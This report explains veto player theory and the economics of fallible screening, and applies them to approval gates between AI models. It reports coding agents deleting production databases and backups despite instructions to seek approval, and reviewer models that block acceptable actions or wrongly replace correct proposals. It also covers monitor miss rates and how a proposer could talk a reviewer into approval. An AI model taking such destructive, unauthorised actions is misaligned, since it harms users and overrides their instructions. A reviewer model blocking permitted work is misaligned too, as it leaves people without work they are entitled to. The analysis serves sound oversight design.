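# Veto players, status-quo bias and the costs of stacking checks

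## What an approval gate is and the two ways it can fail

An approval gate is a point in a process where an action stops unless a reviewer approves it. In the United States, a bill stops unless the Senate passes it, and many companies hold large payments until a second person signs. Gates block harmful actions, but they also block some acceptable ones. Political scientists and economists have long studied this trade-off, and software companies now face it too because they have begun to put gates between AI models.

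An employee at a company that runs several chains of shops might ask an AI agent (a language model that can operate software) to update the store schedules of one brand. The agent drafts a change to the database. A second model checks whether the draft stays within that brand and the employee's permissions. If it approves, a third component, the only one with access to the database, writes the change. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a system of this kind on a commercial platform and calls the three components Worker, Critic and ToolGateway. One aim is to prevent an agent from misreading a request and altering settings across brands, at hundreds of locations. The Critic can send a draft back for revision, up to a fixed number of rounds. If the rounds run out without an approval, the task ends as blocked and the database stays unchanged.

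Such a system is a pipeline in which separate AI models, or separate instances of one model, propose, review and carry out actions. The reviewer at a gate may be a person, a committee or a model. The status quo is whatever continues if nobody approves anything, in this case the old schedules. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), the political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term for the policy that any new policy would replace, and he calls anyone who must agree to the change a veto player. The central concept in his theory is the winset, the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo.

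Telling an agent to ask first does not create an approval gate, because the agent can still act without asking. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a live company database even though its user had told it not to proceed without human approval (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 another coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all the backups without anyone's approval. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) notes that this agent also had instructions against destructive commands.

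The reviewer at a plain approval gate can approve or block a proposal but cannot substitute its own action. A reviewer that only advises has less power than this. For example, the tool in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* comments on proposed code changes and leaves the approval to a human. Other reviewers have more power than a gate gives them. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) let a reviewing model replace proposals outright. On 96 policy-choice tasks, each of two small open-weight models replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. When Ali allowed a replacement only if the reviewer had documented a rule violation and a valid repair, all 96 correct proposals survived.

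### False alarms and misses

A reviewer can fail by blocking an acceptable action, which is a false alarm, or by approving a harmful one, which is a miss. The false-alarm rate is a percentage of the acceptable actions and the miss rate is a percentage of the harmful ones, so the rates have different denominators.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a widely used approval gate called "auto mode", in which a second model checks shell commands and other risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this model blocked 0.4% of the benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions. It approved 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. That is only about nine misses, so the 17% is a rough estimate.

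Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, then tested the same gate on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as "cancel my stale job" where several similar jobs belonged to different people. Across 253 actions, they found a miss rate of 81.0% and a false-alarm rate of 19.8%. Part of the gap comes from file edits, which the design exempts from review but Ji and colleagues counted. Among the 160 actions the reviewer examined, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The two sets of figures do not contradict each other, because an error rate describes a reviewer on a particular workload and needs a fresh test before it is applied to another.

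Papers label the two errors inconsistently. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the paper that founded the economics of fallible screening, call rejecting a good project a Type I error and accepting a bad one a Type II error. Anthropic and Ji and colleagues treat "block" as the positive result, so blocking an acceptable action is a false positive. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), on AI reviewers of code, does the same. But Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, and *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) treat "the code is correct" as the positive result, so accepting incorrect code is a false positive and rejecting correct code is a false negative.

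| Source | Acceptable action blocked | Harmful action approved |
|---|---|---|
| Sah and Stiglitz | Type I error | Type II error |
| Anthropic; Ji and colleagues | False positive | False negative |
| Jin and Chen | False negative | False positive |

The mix-up can reverse a conclusion. Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, for a verdict on short programs together with an explanation and a repair. On one benchmark, it rejected 73.2% of the correct programs and let no buggy ones through. The paper reports the second result as a false-positive rate of 0%, which a reader used to Anthropic's labels would take to mean that GPT-4o never blocked good code. From here on, this report labels every such figure a false alarm or a miss, whatever term the source uses.

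### A thousand proposed actions

Suppose that a pipeline proposes 1,000 actions and that 20 of them are harmful, a base rate of 2%. The reviewer misses 20% of harmful actions and blocks 5% of acceptable ones. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but the miss rate is close to Anthropic's 17%, and the false-alarm rate lies between Anthropic's 0.4% and the far higher rates that Jin and Chen found.

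| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Approved | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

In a set of 1,000 actions, one gate cuts the number of harmful actions that go ahead from 20 to 4. It also blocks 49 acceptable actions, so about three out of four blocks are false alarms. This happens even though the reviewer approves 95% of acceptable actions, because they outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. If 200 of the 1,000 actions were harmful, the same reviewer would block 160 harmful actions and 40 acceptable ones, and four out of five blocks would be correct.

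Whether the gate is worth having depends on what each error costs. Write *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Let *H* be the loss from a harmful action that goes ahead and *C* the loss from an acceptable action that does not. Leaving aside the cost of running the reviewer, the gate pays for itself when

*b*(1 − *m*)*H* > (1 − *b*)*f C*.

In the example, that means 16*H* > 49*C*, so a harmful action has to be a little over three times as bad as the loss of an acceptable one. Deleting a production database is easily that bad. If only 2 of the thousand actions were harmful, the factor would be about 31. *C* also depends partly on design. In auto mode, a blocked agent receives the reason and may try a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry, whereas the whole task would be lost if a block ended it.

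In Ali's experiments, the best review rule depended on the mix of proposals. On tasks about choosing public projects, restricting the reviewer helped one model only when more than 46.2% of the rule-abiding proposals were already the best available, and helped the other only when more than 68.3% were. Below those thresholds, the freer reviewer did better because more of the proposals could be improved.

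Lowering one error rate also tends to raise the other. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports the effect of adding one sentence to an AI reviewer's instructions, directing it to look for whatever the visible tests did not cover. Over eight readings of each program, the reviewer blocked 67 of 110 defective programs at least once, up from 33. The false-alarm rate rose by 20.7 percentage points. In the thousand-action example, an increase of that size would mean blocking about 200 more acceptable actions to catch at most 4 more harmful ones.

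### Disagreement and error

Counting false alarms requires someone to have decided which actions are acceptable, and often nobody has. A reviewer may refuse an action because it wants a different outcome from the proposer, or because it wants the same outcome but misjudges whether the action would help achieve it.

Tsebelis's theory is about disagreement. In one of his cases, a right-wing majority in the French parliament tried to pass measures as government ordinances, which needed President Mitterrand's signature. He refused to sign, so the majority introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. On Tsebelis's account, nobody had made a mistake. The president and the majority had different preferences, and a president from the majority's own camp would not have changed the outcome. Whether such a refusal is good or bad depends on what one thinks of the status quo.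 Tsebelis calls this a tautology that people often ignore.

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, everyone wants profitable projects, and a reviewer passes a project with net profit *x* with probability *p*(*x*). Better projects are more likely to pass, but some good ones are rejected and some bad ones get through. If judgement were faultless, *p*(*x*) would be 1 for every profitable project and 0 for every unprofitable one, and a second reviewer would always agree with the first. How an organisation arranges its reviewers therefore matters in this model only because they err, whereas in Tsebelis's model reviewers with perfect judgement can still block everything because they want different things.

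The two failures have different remedies. Better evidence, a clearer description of the action or a more capable reviewer can reduce errors. These remedies don't change the decision of a reviewer that understands the proposal and prefers the status quo. In that case, the proposer has to change the proposal, strike a bargain or find another route.

In a pipeline of AI models, the two failures are hard to tell apart from outside. Pan and Hou give their Critic separate instructions that are more conservative than the Worker's. When the Critic rejects a change, it may have misread the change, or its instructions may set a stricter standard than the Worker's. The log shows a rejection in both cases, so someone has to read the individual verdicts to find out which happened. Anthropic did this for auto mode's misses and found that in most of them the reviewing model had recognised the danger but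 misjudged whether the user had consented to it. Those misses are errors in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, because the standard itself was not in dispute.

### Dispersing power and catching errors

Checks serve two purposes that correspond to these two reasons for refusal. Alexander Hamilton gave both in *The Federalist 73* (1788), where he defended the president's veto under the proposed American constitution. The main purpose was to let the president defend his office against a legislature that might otherwise absorb its powers. The secondary one was to lower the chance of bad laws passed "through haste, inadvertence, or design". He conceded that the veto could also stop good laws, but argued that American laws changed too often anyway, so losing a few good ones would do little harm. In terms of the example, he held that the 16 outweigh the 49 and that leaving things as they are does little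 harm. The first is a judgement about which errors matter more, and the second is a claim about the status quo that will not hold everywhere.

Designers of AI systems have borrowed from both lines of thought. In *AgentCity* (2026), a scheme for economies of autonomous agents, each of three branches constrains the other two. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) also separates the powers to propose, decide and authorise, but its aim is to stop any single component from turning a language model's mistake into an action. Pan and Hou compare their Worker, Critic and ToolGateway to a legislature, a court and an executive, but most of the failures they list are plain errors, such as misreading the scope of a task or continuing a plan after one of its steps has failed.

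An approval gate designed to disperse power may do little to catch errors, and vice versa. To disperse power, it needs a reviewer whom the proposer cannot overrule, replace or defund, which is why Hamilton opens the same essay by discussing the president's salary. Good judgement is secondary, because even a mediocre rival can stop a takeover. To catch errors, the reviewer needs good information and a tendency to make different mistakes from the proposer's, while protection from the proposer matters less.

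Suppose a company uses two copies of one model, with separate passwords, as the proposer and the reviewer. Neither copy can act alone, so the company has dispersed power, but both may misread the request about store schedules in the same way. Anthropic's Code Review is the reverse case, because it looks for errors but cannot block a code change. By Anthropic's own count, the share of code changes at the company that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the tool was introduced. A check on power requires a reviewer with interests of its own, and such a reviewer will also refuse harmless actions that conflict with those interests. Anyone relying on it to catch errors will see those refusals as false alarms.

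The two purposes can also conflict over what the reviewer gets to see. Auto mode hides the agent's explanations from the reviewing model so that the agent cannot talk it into an approval. It also hides the output of the agent's tools, so the reviewer cannot tell whether a job number came from a real lookup or the agent made it up. Anthropic found that the shorter record gave better results on its test set of overeager actions, so hiding this information seems to have done little harm there. It would do more harm if the reviewer needed the background to judge an action.

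### Whether more reviewers mean less action

Adding reviewers could cause three problems. The status quo may continue because nothing gets through (inaction). The system may block many acceptable requests and actions (over-refusal). Or people and agents may do the work by a route that avoids the gate (bypass), as the French majority did. Do added reviewers predictably cause these problems?

Adding a reviewer may block very little, because some reviewers rarely refuse anything. Hamilton expected presidents to use the veto too rarely, and pointed out that the British crown had not used its own for a very long time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands. But when the company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed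 a clearly dangerous command, 13.6% of them refused it, while the auto mode reviewer refused 89% of the same commands. The experiment measured how often dangerous commands were approved, not how often safe ones were refused, and Anthropic has a product to promote. Even so, a gate staffed by those testers would cause very little inaction and give very little protection. How much a further reviewer blocks depends on how the pipeline combines the verdicts, whether the reviewers make the same mistakes and whether each tends to approve or refuse, and the harm from that blocking depends on whether doing nothing is safe.

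## Tsebelis's theory of veto players

Tsebelis's theory does not model error, so adding a required approval matters only if the new approver wants something different from the others. The theory gives exact conditions under which such a disagreement blocks a change.

In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) compares governments by their veto players, the actors who have to agree before a law can change. This groups Italy with the United States, because each has many veto players, and Britain with Greece, because each has one. Political scientists used to sort countries into pairs of categories: presidential or parliamentary, one legislative chamber or two, two parties or many. Tsebelis asks how anyone could use these categories to compare the United States, which has a president, two chambers and two weak parties, with Denmark, which has a parliamentary government, one chamber and many strong parties.

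Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, uses the term "institutional veto players" for those established by the constitution, such as a president or a legislative chamber. The parties in a coalition government are partisan veto players, because any of them can stop a bill by threatening to leave. A veto player can be an individual, like a president, or a collective that decides by vote, like a chamber or a party. An individual has consistent preferences, but a group that votes may not, because one majority of its members can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

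### The winset and the core

To work out what a set of veto players could agree on, Tsebelis treats a policy as a point in space, with one dimension for each issue. Each veto player has an ideal point, the policy it would choose if it decided alone, and prefers policies closer to that point. Suppose there are two issues, such as the sizes of the defence and social security budgets. The policies that a player likes exactly as much as the status quo then form a circle around its ideal point, and the player would accept any policy inside the circle. The winset is the area where all the veto players' circles overlap.

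Suppose a sales tax stands at 8% and two parties must agree to any change. One party wants a rate of 2% and the other wants 4%. The current rate is 4 points from the second party's ideal, so that party accepts any rate closer than that, meaning any rate between 0% and 8%. The party that wants 2% accepts all of those rates too. The winset is therefore every rate between 0% and 8%, excluding both end points, because the party that wants 4% would be no better off at 0% than it is now.

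The effect of a further veto player depends on what it wants:

| Ideal rates of the veto players | Winset: rates that all of them prefer to 8% | Core: rates that they could never agree to change |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 0% to 8% | 2% to 4% |
| 2%, 4% and 3% | 0% to 8% | 2% to 4% |
| 2%, 4% and 7% | 6% to 8% | 2% to 7% |
| 2%, 4% and 9% | none | 2% to 9% |

A third player that wants 3% changes nothing, because it accepts every rate that the other two accept. If it wants 7%, the current rate is one point above its ideal, so it rejects any cut of 2 points or more. If it wants 9%, no change can pass, because it rejects every cut and the other two reject every rise.

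With the player at 9%, the tax stays at 8% even though all three players want to change it. It stays only because all three must agree to any change. This rule would protect the existing rate just as well if nobody were attached to it, so its effect is separate from the psychological bias that makes people overvalue what they already have.

The last column of the table shows the unanimity core, the set of policies that the veto players cannot unanimously agree to replace. If the tax were 3%, any change would move it further from the rate that one of the two original parties prefers, so that party would refuse. If it were 1% or 5%, both would gain from moving it towards the range between their preferred rates. A small winset and a large core go together, and Wikisum's *Tsebelis*, an archived set of student notes on the 2002 book, treats them as essentially the same thing. However, the winset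 depends on where the status quo is and the core does not, so the core is more useful to someone who has to choose an approval rule before knowing which proposals will come up.

Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS*, defines policy stability as the "difficulty of changing the status quo". He measures it by the size of the winset, the set of alternatives that could beat the status quo, for reasons given in his 1995 article. A larger winset is more likely to contain an alternative that also satisfies some outside constraint, such as a spending limit. When the winset is small, all the alternatives in it lie close to the status quo, so a change may not be worth negotiating, and any change that happens will be minor.

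A large winset makes change possible but doesn't make it likely. Tsebelis stresses that many veto players with distant ideal points are sufficient for stability, but a country with a single veto player can also be stable. This happens if, for example, the party with all the power is content with a tax of 8%.

The theory also assumes that veto players block whatever would leave them worse off. Ganghof (2003) finds this assumption, which all veto player approaches share, plausible from the outset because veto power is a fact of political life. But a party may accept a policy it dislikes in return for a favour on another issue. Tsebelis leaves out such trades because allowing them would make almost any outcome acceptable and systematic analysis impossible. That is a reasonable choice for building a theory, but it makes the theory overstate blocking wherever favours are easy to trade.

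### Number, distance and cohesion

The 1995 article contains three propositions about what makes the winset smaller.

Tsebelis's proposition about the number of veto players is that adding one never enlarges the winset. A new veto player can reject options the others would accept, but it cannot make them accept options they reject. The larger group's winset is therefore always contained in the smaller group's. Tsebelis writes that the winset "does not increase", since it may stay the same, as it does when the player that wants 3% joins.

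The proposition about distance is that the winset never grows when one veto player moves further from another along the same line. Suppose the party that wanted 4% now wants 7%, while its partner still wants 2%. If both now prefer a rate to 8%, the party would also have preferred that rate to 8% when it wanted 4%, because 4% lies between 2% and 7%. The closer pair can therefore agree on everything the distant pair can, and usually on more. Tsebelis proves the same result in two dimensions from the fact that any side of a triangle is shorter than the other two combined. The move must be along the same line because a player that moves sideways may lose some agreements and gain others.

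The proposition about cohesion, or how close members' views are to one another, concerns collective veto players that decide by simple majority. Policy can be easier to change when a chamber's members disagree than when they are united, because different majorities can form to support different changes.

To measure this, Tsebelis borrows the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches every line with a majority of the members' ideal points on it or to one side, and a majority on it or to the other side. If the yolk has radius *r* and its centre is a distance *d* from the status quo, every policy that some majority prefers to the status quo lies within *d* + 2*r* of the centre. For a lone decision-maker at the centre, *r* is zero, so no policy further away than *d* is acceptable. The more the members disagree, the larger *r* usually is, and the larger the area in which an acceptable change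 might lie.

Tsebelis applies this to the United States. If the House, the Senate and the president were three individuals whose ideal points surrounded the status quo, no change could please all three. But the House and the Senate are groups, so small changes may still win a majority in each. He uses this to explain why Bill Clinton's ambitious health-care plan failed while minor changes later passed.

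The proposition about cohesion is weaker than the other two. The distance *d* + 2*r* is only an outer limit, and the winset inside it can be much smaller or even empty, as Tsebelis acknowledges in a note on the American example. The yolk also tends to shrink as a group gets larger, so the effect may be slight in a chamber with hundreds of members. When there is only one issue and an odd number of members, the effect disappears because the group votes as its median member would.

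### When a veto player adds nothing

The player that wanted a 3% tax had a full veto but no influence on the outcome. Tsebelis says the other veto players "absorb" such a player. Under his rule, a new veto player has no effect if its ideal point lies in the Pareto set of the existing players, the set of policies that nobody can change without making at least one of those players worse off. For two individual veto players, this set is the straight line between their ideal points, and for three it is usually a triangle. The 1995 article had applied absorption only to veto players with identical positions.

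The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the rule is false. Then there is a newcomer whose ideal point lies among those of the existing veto players, and a proposal that all of them prefer to the status quo but the newcomer does not.

The perpendicular bisector of the line from the status quo to the proposal separates the points closer to the proposal from those closer to the status quo. The existing veto players all prefer the proposal, so their ideal points are on the proposal's side. The newcomer prefers the status quo, so its ideal point is on the other side. If all the corners of a triangle are on one side of a straight line, the whole triangle is on that side, and the same holds for the Pareto set of any number of players. The newcomer's ideal point therefore cannot lie inside the existing players' Pareto set, which contradicts the starting assumption.

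If the proposed rate in the tax example is 5%, the midpoint between it and 8% is 6.5%. Both parties' ideal rates are below 6.5%, so every rate between them is too, including 3%.

The rule guarantees that a player in the Pareto set never blocks a change the other players would all accept, wherever the status quo is. A player outside the set may start blocking such changes when the status quo moves, even if it has never blocked one before. For example, a newcomer who wants a 1% tax accepts everything the original two parties would accept while the rate is 8%. If the rate were 1.5%, the two parties would want to raise it and the newcomer would refuse.

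To be absorbed, a new veto player's position must also lie among those of the existing players on every issue that a bill touches. Tsebelis notes that Social Democrats and Christian Democrats may agree on pension reform and disagree about religious schooling. A president whose views on pensions fall between those of the two parties would add no constraint on pensions, but could still block a bill that also dealt with schools. It is harder to say whether AI reviewers that share a base model absorb one another, because they may share errors as well as preferences.

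### Counting veto players

Because of absorption, a list of everyone with a formal veto says little about how hard change will be. Tsebelis therefore counts in three steps:

1. List the individuals and institutions whose agreement the constitution requires.
2. Where a stable majority controls an institution, replace the institution with the parties that make up that majority.
3. Remove every veto player that the others absorb.

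Counting the parties in an institution, rather than the institution itself, can raise the number of veto players. In a parliament of five parties with equal seats, where any three can pass a bill, no single party is necessary, so the parliament is one collective veto player. If three of the parties form a lasting coalition, each becomes necessary, and there are three veto players instead of one. The winset shrinks, so policy can be harder to change in a parliament with a firm majority than in one where alliances shift from bill to bill.

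Tsebelis leaves absorbed players out of his count. If American parties were perfectly disciplined and one held the House, the Senate and the presidency, he would count a single veto player. In practice, alliances in Congress shift, so he counts three and lets the distance between them vary over time. In Germany, the upper house adds a veto player only when its majority differs from that of the lower house.

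Deciding who counts as a veto player sometimes takes judgement. The British House of Lords does not count because it can only delay most bills, although Tsebelis reports, from his work with Jeannette Money, that it has killed bills by delaying them until an election. Italian governments in the 1980s contained five parties, although two of them together held a majority of seats. Tsebelis counts all five, because a small partner that felt ignored could resign and force the parties to negotiate a new government. He later allowed that a party may dislike a policy without wanting a crisis over it, and in that case it is not a veto player. A court counts if it can strike down laws under the constitution, but not if the legislature can overrule it by passing a clearer law.

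Two researchers could therefore count different numbers of veto players in the same government, which makes the theory harder to test. Counting the reviewers in a diagram of an AI pipeline is likewise only the first step.

### Qualified majorities

Many bodies require more than a simple majority, and a stricter voting rule can have the same effect as extra veto players. Suppose a committee of five sets the sales tax, which is now 8%, and its members want 2%, 3%, 4%, 7% and 9%. If three votes are enough, the committee can replace 8% with any rate between 0% and 8%. If it needs four votes, any cut requires the support of the member who wants 7%, and the winset is 6% to 8%. If it needs all five, nothing can replace 8%. These three winsets are the same as those for the two original parties alone, the two parties with an extra player at 7%, and the two parties with an extra player at 9%.

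Internal disagreement can make change easier in a chamber that decides by simple majority. Under a qualified majority, Tsebelis finds that change becomes harder as the gap widens between the middle of the group and the member whose vote completes the required majority. If the committee needs four votes and the fourth member wants 5% instead of 7%, the gap narrows and the winset grows from between 6% and 8% to between 2% and 8%.

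Some bodies in effect require a qualified majority without calling it one. The United States Senate passes bills by simple majority, but it takes 60 of 100 votes to end a filibuster, a speech or other manoeuvre that prevents a vote. A minority party with more than 40 seats can therefore block most major bills. An anti-system party that votes against everything has a similar effect. If it holds one of six equal blocks of seats, a bill that needs the support of four blocks must win four of the remaining five.

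Absence can raise the threshold too. In some procedures, the European Parliament needs the votes of more than half of all its members. If a quarter are absent, two-thirds of those present have to agree, and if a third are absent, three-quarters do. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against. An AI pipeline that requires three approvals from four reviewers would have the same problem if one reviewer failed to respond, because the other three would all have to approve.

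Stacking several voting requirements does not necessarily make a decision much harder to reach. The European Union's Treaty of Nice (2001) required proposals in the Council of Ministers, where the member governments vote, to pass three tests: a qualified majority of weighted votes, a majority of countries, and 62% of the population. Tsebelis reports that, of the possible coalitions among 25 member states, 1,204,448 would pass the weighted-vote test alone and 1,203,736 would pass all three, so the second and third tests together ruled out only 712. Almost all of the difficulty came from the weighted-vote test. A proposed constitution dropped that test and lowered the population threshold to 60%, which would have raised the share of coalitions that could pass a law from 3.6% to 22.5%. The text that governments adopted in 2004 used other thresholds, under which the share would have been 10.1%.

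These percentages treat every coalition as equally likely, but governments with similar views vote together far more often than others. Tsebelis says he would rather have used the governments' preferences, but nobody yet knew how the new members would vote. The figures therefore compare the strictness of the rules and do not predict how often the Council would act.

### Who makes the proposal

A winset usually contains many policies, and the veto players do not like them equally. Tsebelis uses the term "agenda setter" for a veto player that can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The agenda setter proposes the policy it likes best among those the others would accept.

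When only the parties at 2% and 4% have a veto, each prefers the other's ideal rate to 8% and would accept it. The tax therefore becomes 2% if the first party makes the offer and 4% if the second does. Once the player at 7% also has a veto, both parties do best by proposing a rate just above 6%, the lowest that the new player will accept. The new player would propose 7%. The choice of proposer now changes the rate by about one point instead of two. With a veto player at 9%, it makes no difference, because no offer would succeed. Tsebelis concludes that the agenda setter's power generally shrinks as policy stability grows.

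In the United States, Congress writes the bill and the president can only sign or veto it, so Congress has the advantage on legislation. In a parliamentary system, the government writes most bills and can use procedural rules to pass them largely unchanged. The power to propose laws therefore lies with the legislature in presidential systems and with the executive in parliamentary ones, the reverse of what the names suggest. Tsebelis takes American presidents' repeated requests for a line-item veto, which would let them strike out parts of a bill, as a sign of their weak position.

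In his 2002 book, Tsebelis traces the idea to the Roman historian Livy, who wrote that the tribunes of the common people had become objects of contempt. They could protest with their veto, but the other side held the executive power.

An agenda setter can sometimes bypass the other veto players. If a president can put a question directly to the voters and their answer overrides the legislature, the president needs only their approval. Voters may still refuse, as they did when Charles de Gaulle lost a referendum in 1969.

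In a pipeline of AI roles, the planning role is the agenda setter. In Pan and Hou's system, that is the Worker. If the Critic would approve any of ten drafts, the Worker decides which one takes effect. Approval therefore shows that a draft met the Critic's standard, but the Critic may have preferred another. Adding reviewers with different standards narrows the planner's choice even if none of them blocks a draft. Tsebelis's model fits imperfectly because the Critic can ask for revisions, which gives it some influence over the next draft.

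### Whether stability is good

Tsebelis takes no general position on whether policy stability is desirable, because the value of a veto depends on the status quo it protects. Political scientists often want governments that can solve problems quickly, while many economists want governments that cannot easily change the rules people relied on when they invested. Tsebelis says that a capacity for rapid change was valuable in France before the Revolution and in South Africa under apartheid, where small minorities controlled the government. Once a country has established civil rights, however, he thinks it is better if they are hard to remove. He adds in the 2000 article that Americans who like their constitution have no reason to blame Congress and the president when little happens, because it was designed to make change difficult.

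Tsebelis applies the same reasoning to public finances. Other scholars had argued that governments with many veto players run large deficits because each player demands its share of the budget. He instead expects such governments to continue their existing budget policies. Italy and Switzerland both have many veto players, so Italy would keep its high deficits and Switzerland its low ones.

One set of institutions cannot provide both quick change and stability on the same question, but a country can use different institutions for different questions. The United States leaves monetary policy to an independent agency, so changing interest rates does not require the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. Scandinavian countries do the opposite with wages, involving employers' associations, unions and the government in setting them.

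Stable policy can also make other parts of a political system less stable. A coalition that cannot respond to a crisis may collapse, and in a presidential system the army may take over. Judges and civil servants gain freedom because a divided legislature cannot easily overrule them. Tsebelis points to the Supreme Court's decisions on school desegregation and abortion, which made changes that would have been very hard to get through Congress. A high barrier to legislation can therefore shift decisions to judges and officials, although he claims only that many veto players give them the opportunity, which they may choose not to use.

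Tsebelis compares proposals throughout his analysis with what happens if the veto players fail to agree. He concedes that "default solution" would be a more accurate term for this than "status quo", because the two can differ. If the law keeps last year's budget in force until parliament passes a new one, a party that blocks the new budget preserves last year's spending. Without such a rule, the same veto could leave public offices without money. A veto player that prefers last year's budget to the new one might still vote for the new one, because last year's is no longer available.

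## Gridlock in legislatures: the evidence and the objections

Nobody can observe a winset directly, so researchers usually test Tsebelis's theory by counting laws. If the theory is right, governments whose veto players want very different things should pass fewer important laws than those whose veto players agree. Some tests find this and others do not, partly because it is hard to tell who really has a veto.

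### Labour laws and reforms in Western Europe

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, counted significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen Western European countries from 1981 to 1991. He identified them from NATLEX, the International Labour Organization's database of labour laws, and from an international encyclopedia of labour law. He left out minor laws because a government may pass many of them even when its members agree on nothing important. Only 75 laws qualified, about five per country.

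For each government, Tsebelis measured the distance on a left-right scale between the two most extreme veto players. On a single scale, any change these two both accept is also acceptable to the players between them. Governments with a larger distance produced fewer significant laws, even after he controlled for how long each one lasted and how much it differed from its predecessor.

The most divided government passed only about one law fewer than a single-party government, according to Ganghof (2003) in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*. He adds that the relationship is no longer statistically significant without four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of them stayed in office for a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws.

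Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) used far more data in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. They recorded about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries over roughly twenty years from the mid-1980s, drawing mainly on more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit. They counted only concrete measures, such as a new five-day qualifying period for unemployment benefit, and excluded general statements, such as one that the government had begun to fight unemployment.

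Across all governments, the distance between the governing parties had no clear effect on the number of reforms. It did have a clear effect in minimal winning cabinets, coalitions that lose their majority if any party leaves. In these, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year when the parties were closest to about 14 when they were furthest apart. In the other governments, the predicted number rose slightly with distance, but the estimated effect is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

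This pattern makes sense if many governing parties lack a real veto. Some coalitions include more parties than they need, so the others can outvote at least one of them. A minority government needs votes from outside the cabinet, so an opposition party may hold a veto that the researchers did not count. Tsebelis counted every governing party in these cases too, as he did for Italy, but Angelova and colleagues point out that the effect in his data was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets. Their data set is much larger than his, but it overlaps with his in countries and years, so it is not a fully independent confirmation.

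Angelova and colleagues also found that governments passed about a quarter more reforms in recession years, and more when their positions differed sharply from their predecessors'. A count of reforms therefore reflects how much a government wants to change as well as how hard change is. It also gives large and small reforms equal weight. A divided coalition that could agree only on small steps might take many of them, which would hide the effect Tsebelis predicts.

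Other tests have had mixed results. Becher (2009), in *Constraining Ministerial Power*, studied labour-market reforms in industrial democracies from 1973 to 2000 and found that veto players limited what ministers could do. But Angelova and colleagues also cite a study of Irish bills that found only a marginal effect and a study of 52 international labour conventions that found none.

A weak average effect is partly to be expected, because having few veto players allows change but does not require it. Tsebelis's 2022 study of constitutional amendments in 94 democracies found, according to a summary by the textbook site PoliSciData, that a low barrier to amendment was necessary for significant amendments but did not guarantee them. A comparison of averages does not separate countries that could not change their constitutions from those that did not want to.

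### Divided government in the United States

American government is divided when the president's party does not control both the House and the Senate. Division puts more distance between the veto players, so it should reduce the number of major laws. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew identified 267 major laws passed between 1946 and 1990, using journalists' reviews of each year and the later judgements of policy specialists. Time's *Will a Divided Congress Mean Gridlock?* gives his averages as 13 major laws per two-year Congress when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers, and 12 when control was divided.

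Mayhew counted the laws that passed but not the proposals that failed. A Congress that passes 12 of 15 proposed reforms is less gridlocked than one that passes 12 of 40. In *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock* (1999), Sarah Binder used New York Times editorials to estimate which issues were on the agenda, and found that a larger share of them failed under divided government. She also found that a larger share failed when the House and Senate were further apart on policy.

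Another reply accepts Mayhew's figures and attributes them to the Senate filibuster, because of which most major bills need votes from both parties even when one party controls the presidency and both chambers. In 1964, for example, ending a filibuster took two-thirds of the senators voting. Democrats held 67 of the 100 seats, but 23 of them voted against ending the filibuster of the Civil Rights Act, and it ended only because 27 Republicans joined the other 44 Democrats. The Senate lowered the threshold to 60 votes in 1975. This explanation fits the later part of Mayhew's period better, because filibusters were much rarer earlier.

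Keith Krehbiel built a model on this idea in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). He arranges legislators on a line from left to right and identifies those whose votes are needed to change policy. Suppose a single chamber has 100 senators. Senator 1 wants a policy of 1, senator 2 wants 2, and so on up to 100. The president is on the left and wants 10.

A bill that moves policy to the left needs 60 votes to end a filibuster. The easiest 60 to win are senators 1 to 60, so the bill depends on senator 60, the filibuster pivot. The president usually vetoes a bill that moves policy to the right, and overriding the veto takes 67 votes. The easiest 67 to win are senators 34 to 100, so that bill depends on senator 34, the veto pivot.

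| Current policy | Senators who want to move it towards the middle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | It can move right, to just below 38, the furthest that senator 34 will accept |
| 38 | 62 | It stays: they can end a filibuster but cannot override the veto |
| 55 | 54 | It stays: they cannot end a filibuster |
| 70 | 69 | It can move left to the middle of the chamber, at about 50 |

No policy from 34 to 60 can change. Krehbiel calls this range the gridlock interval. It is the core, as described in the previous section, for a legislature with a filibuster and a veto.

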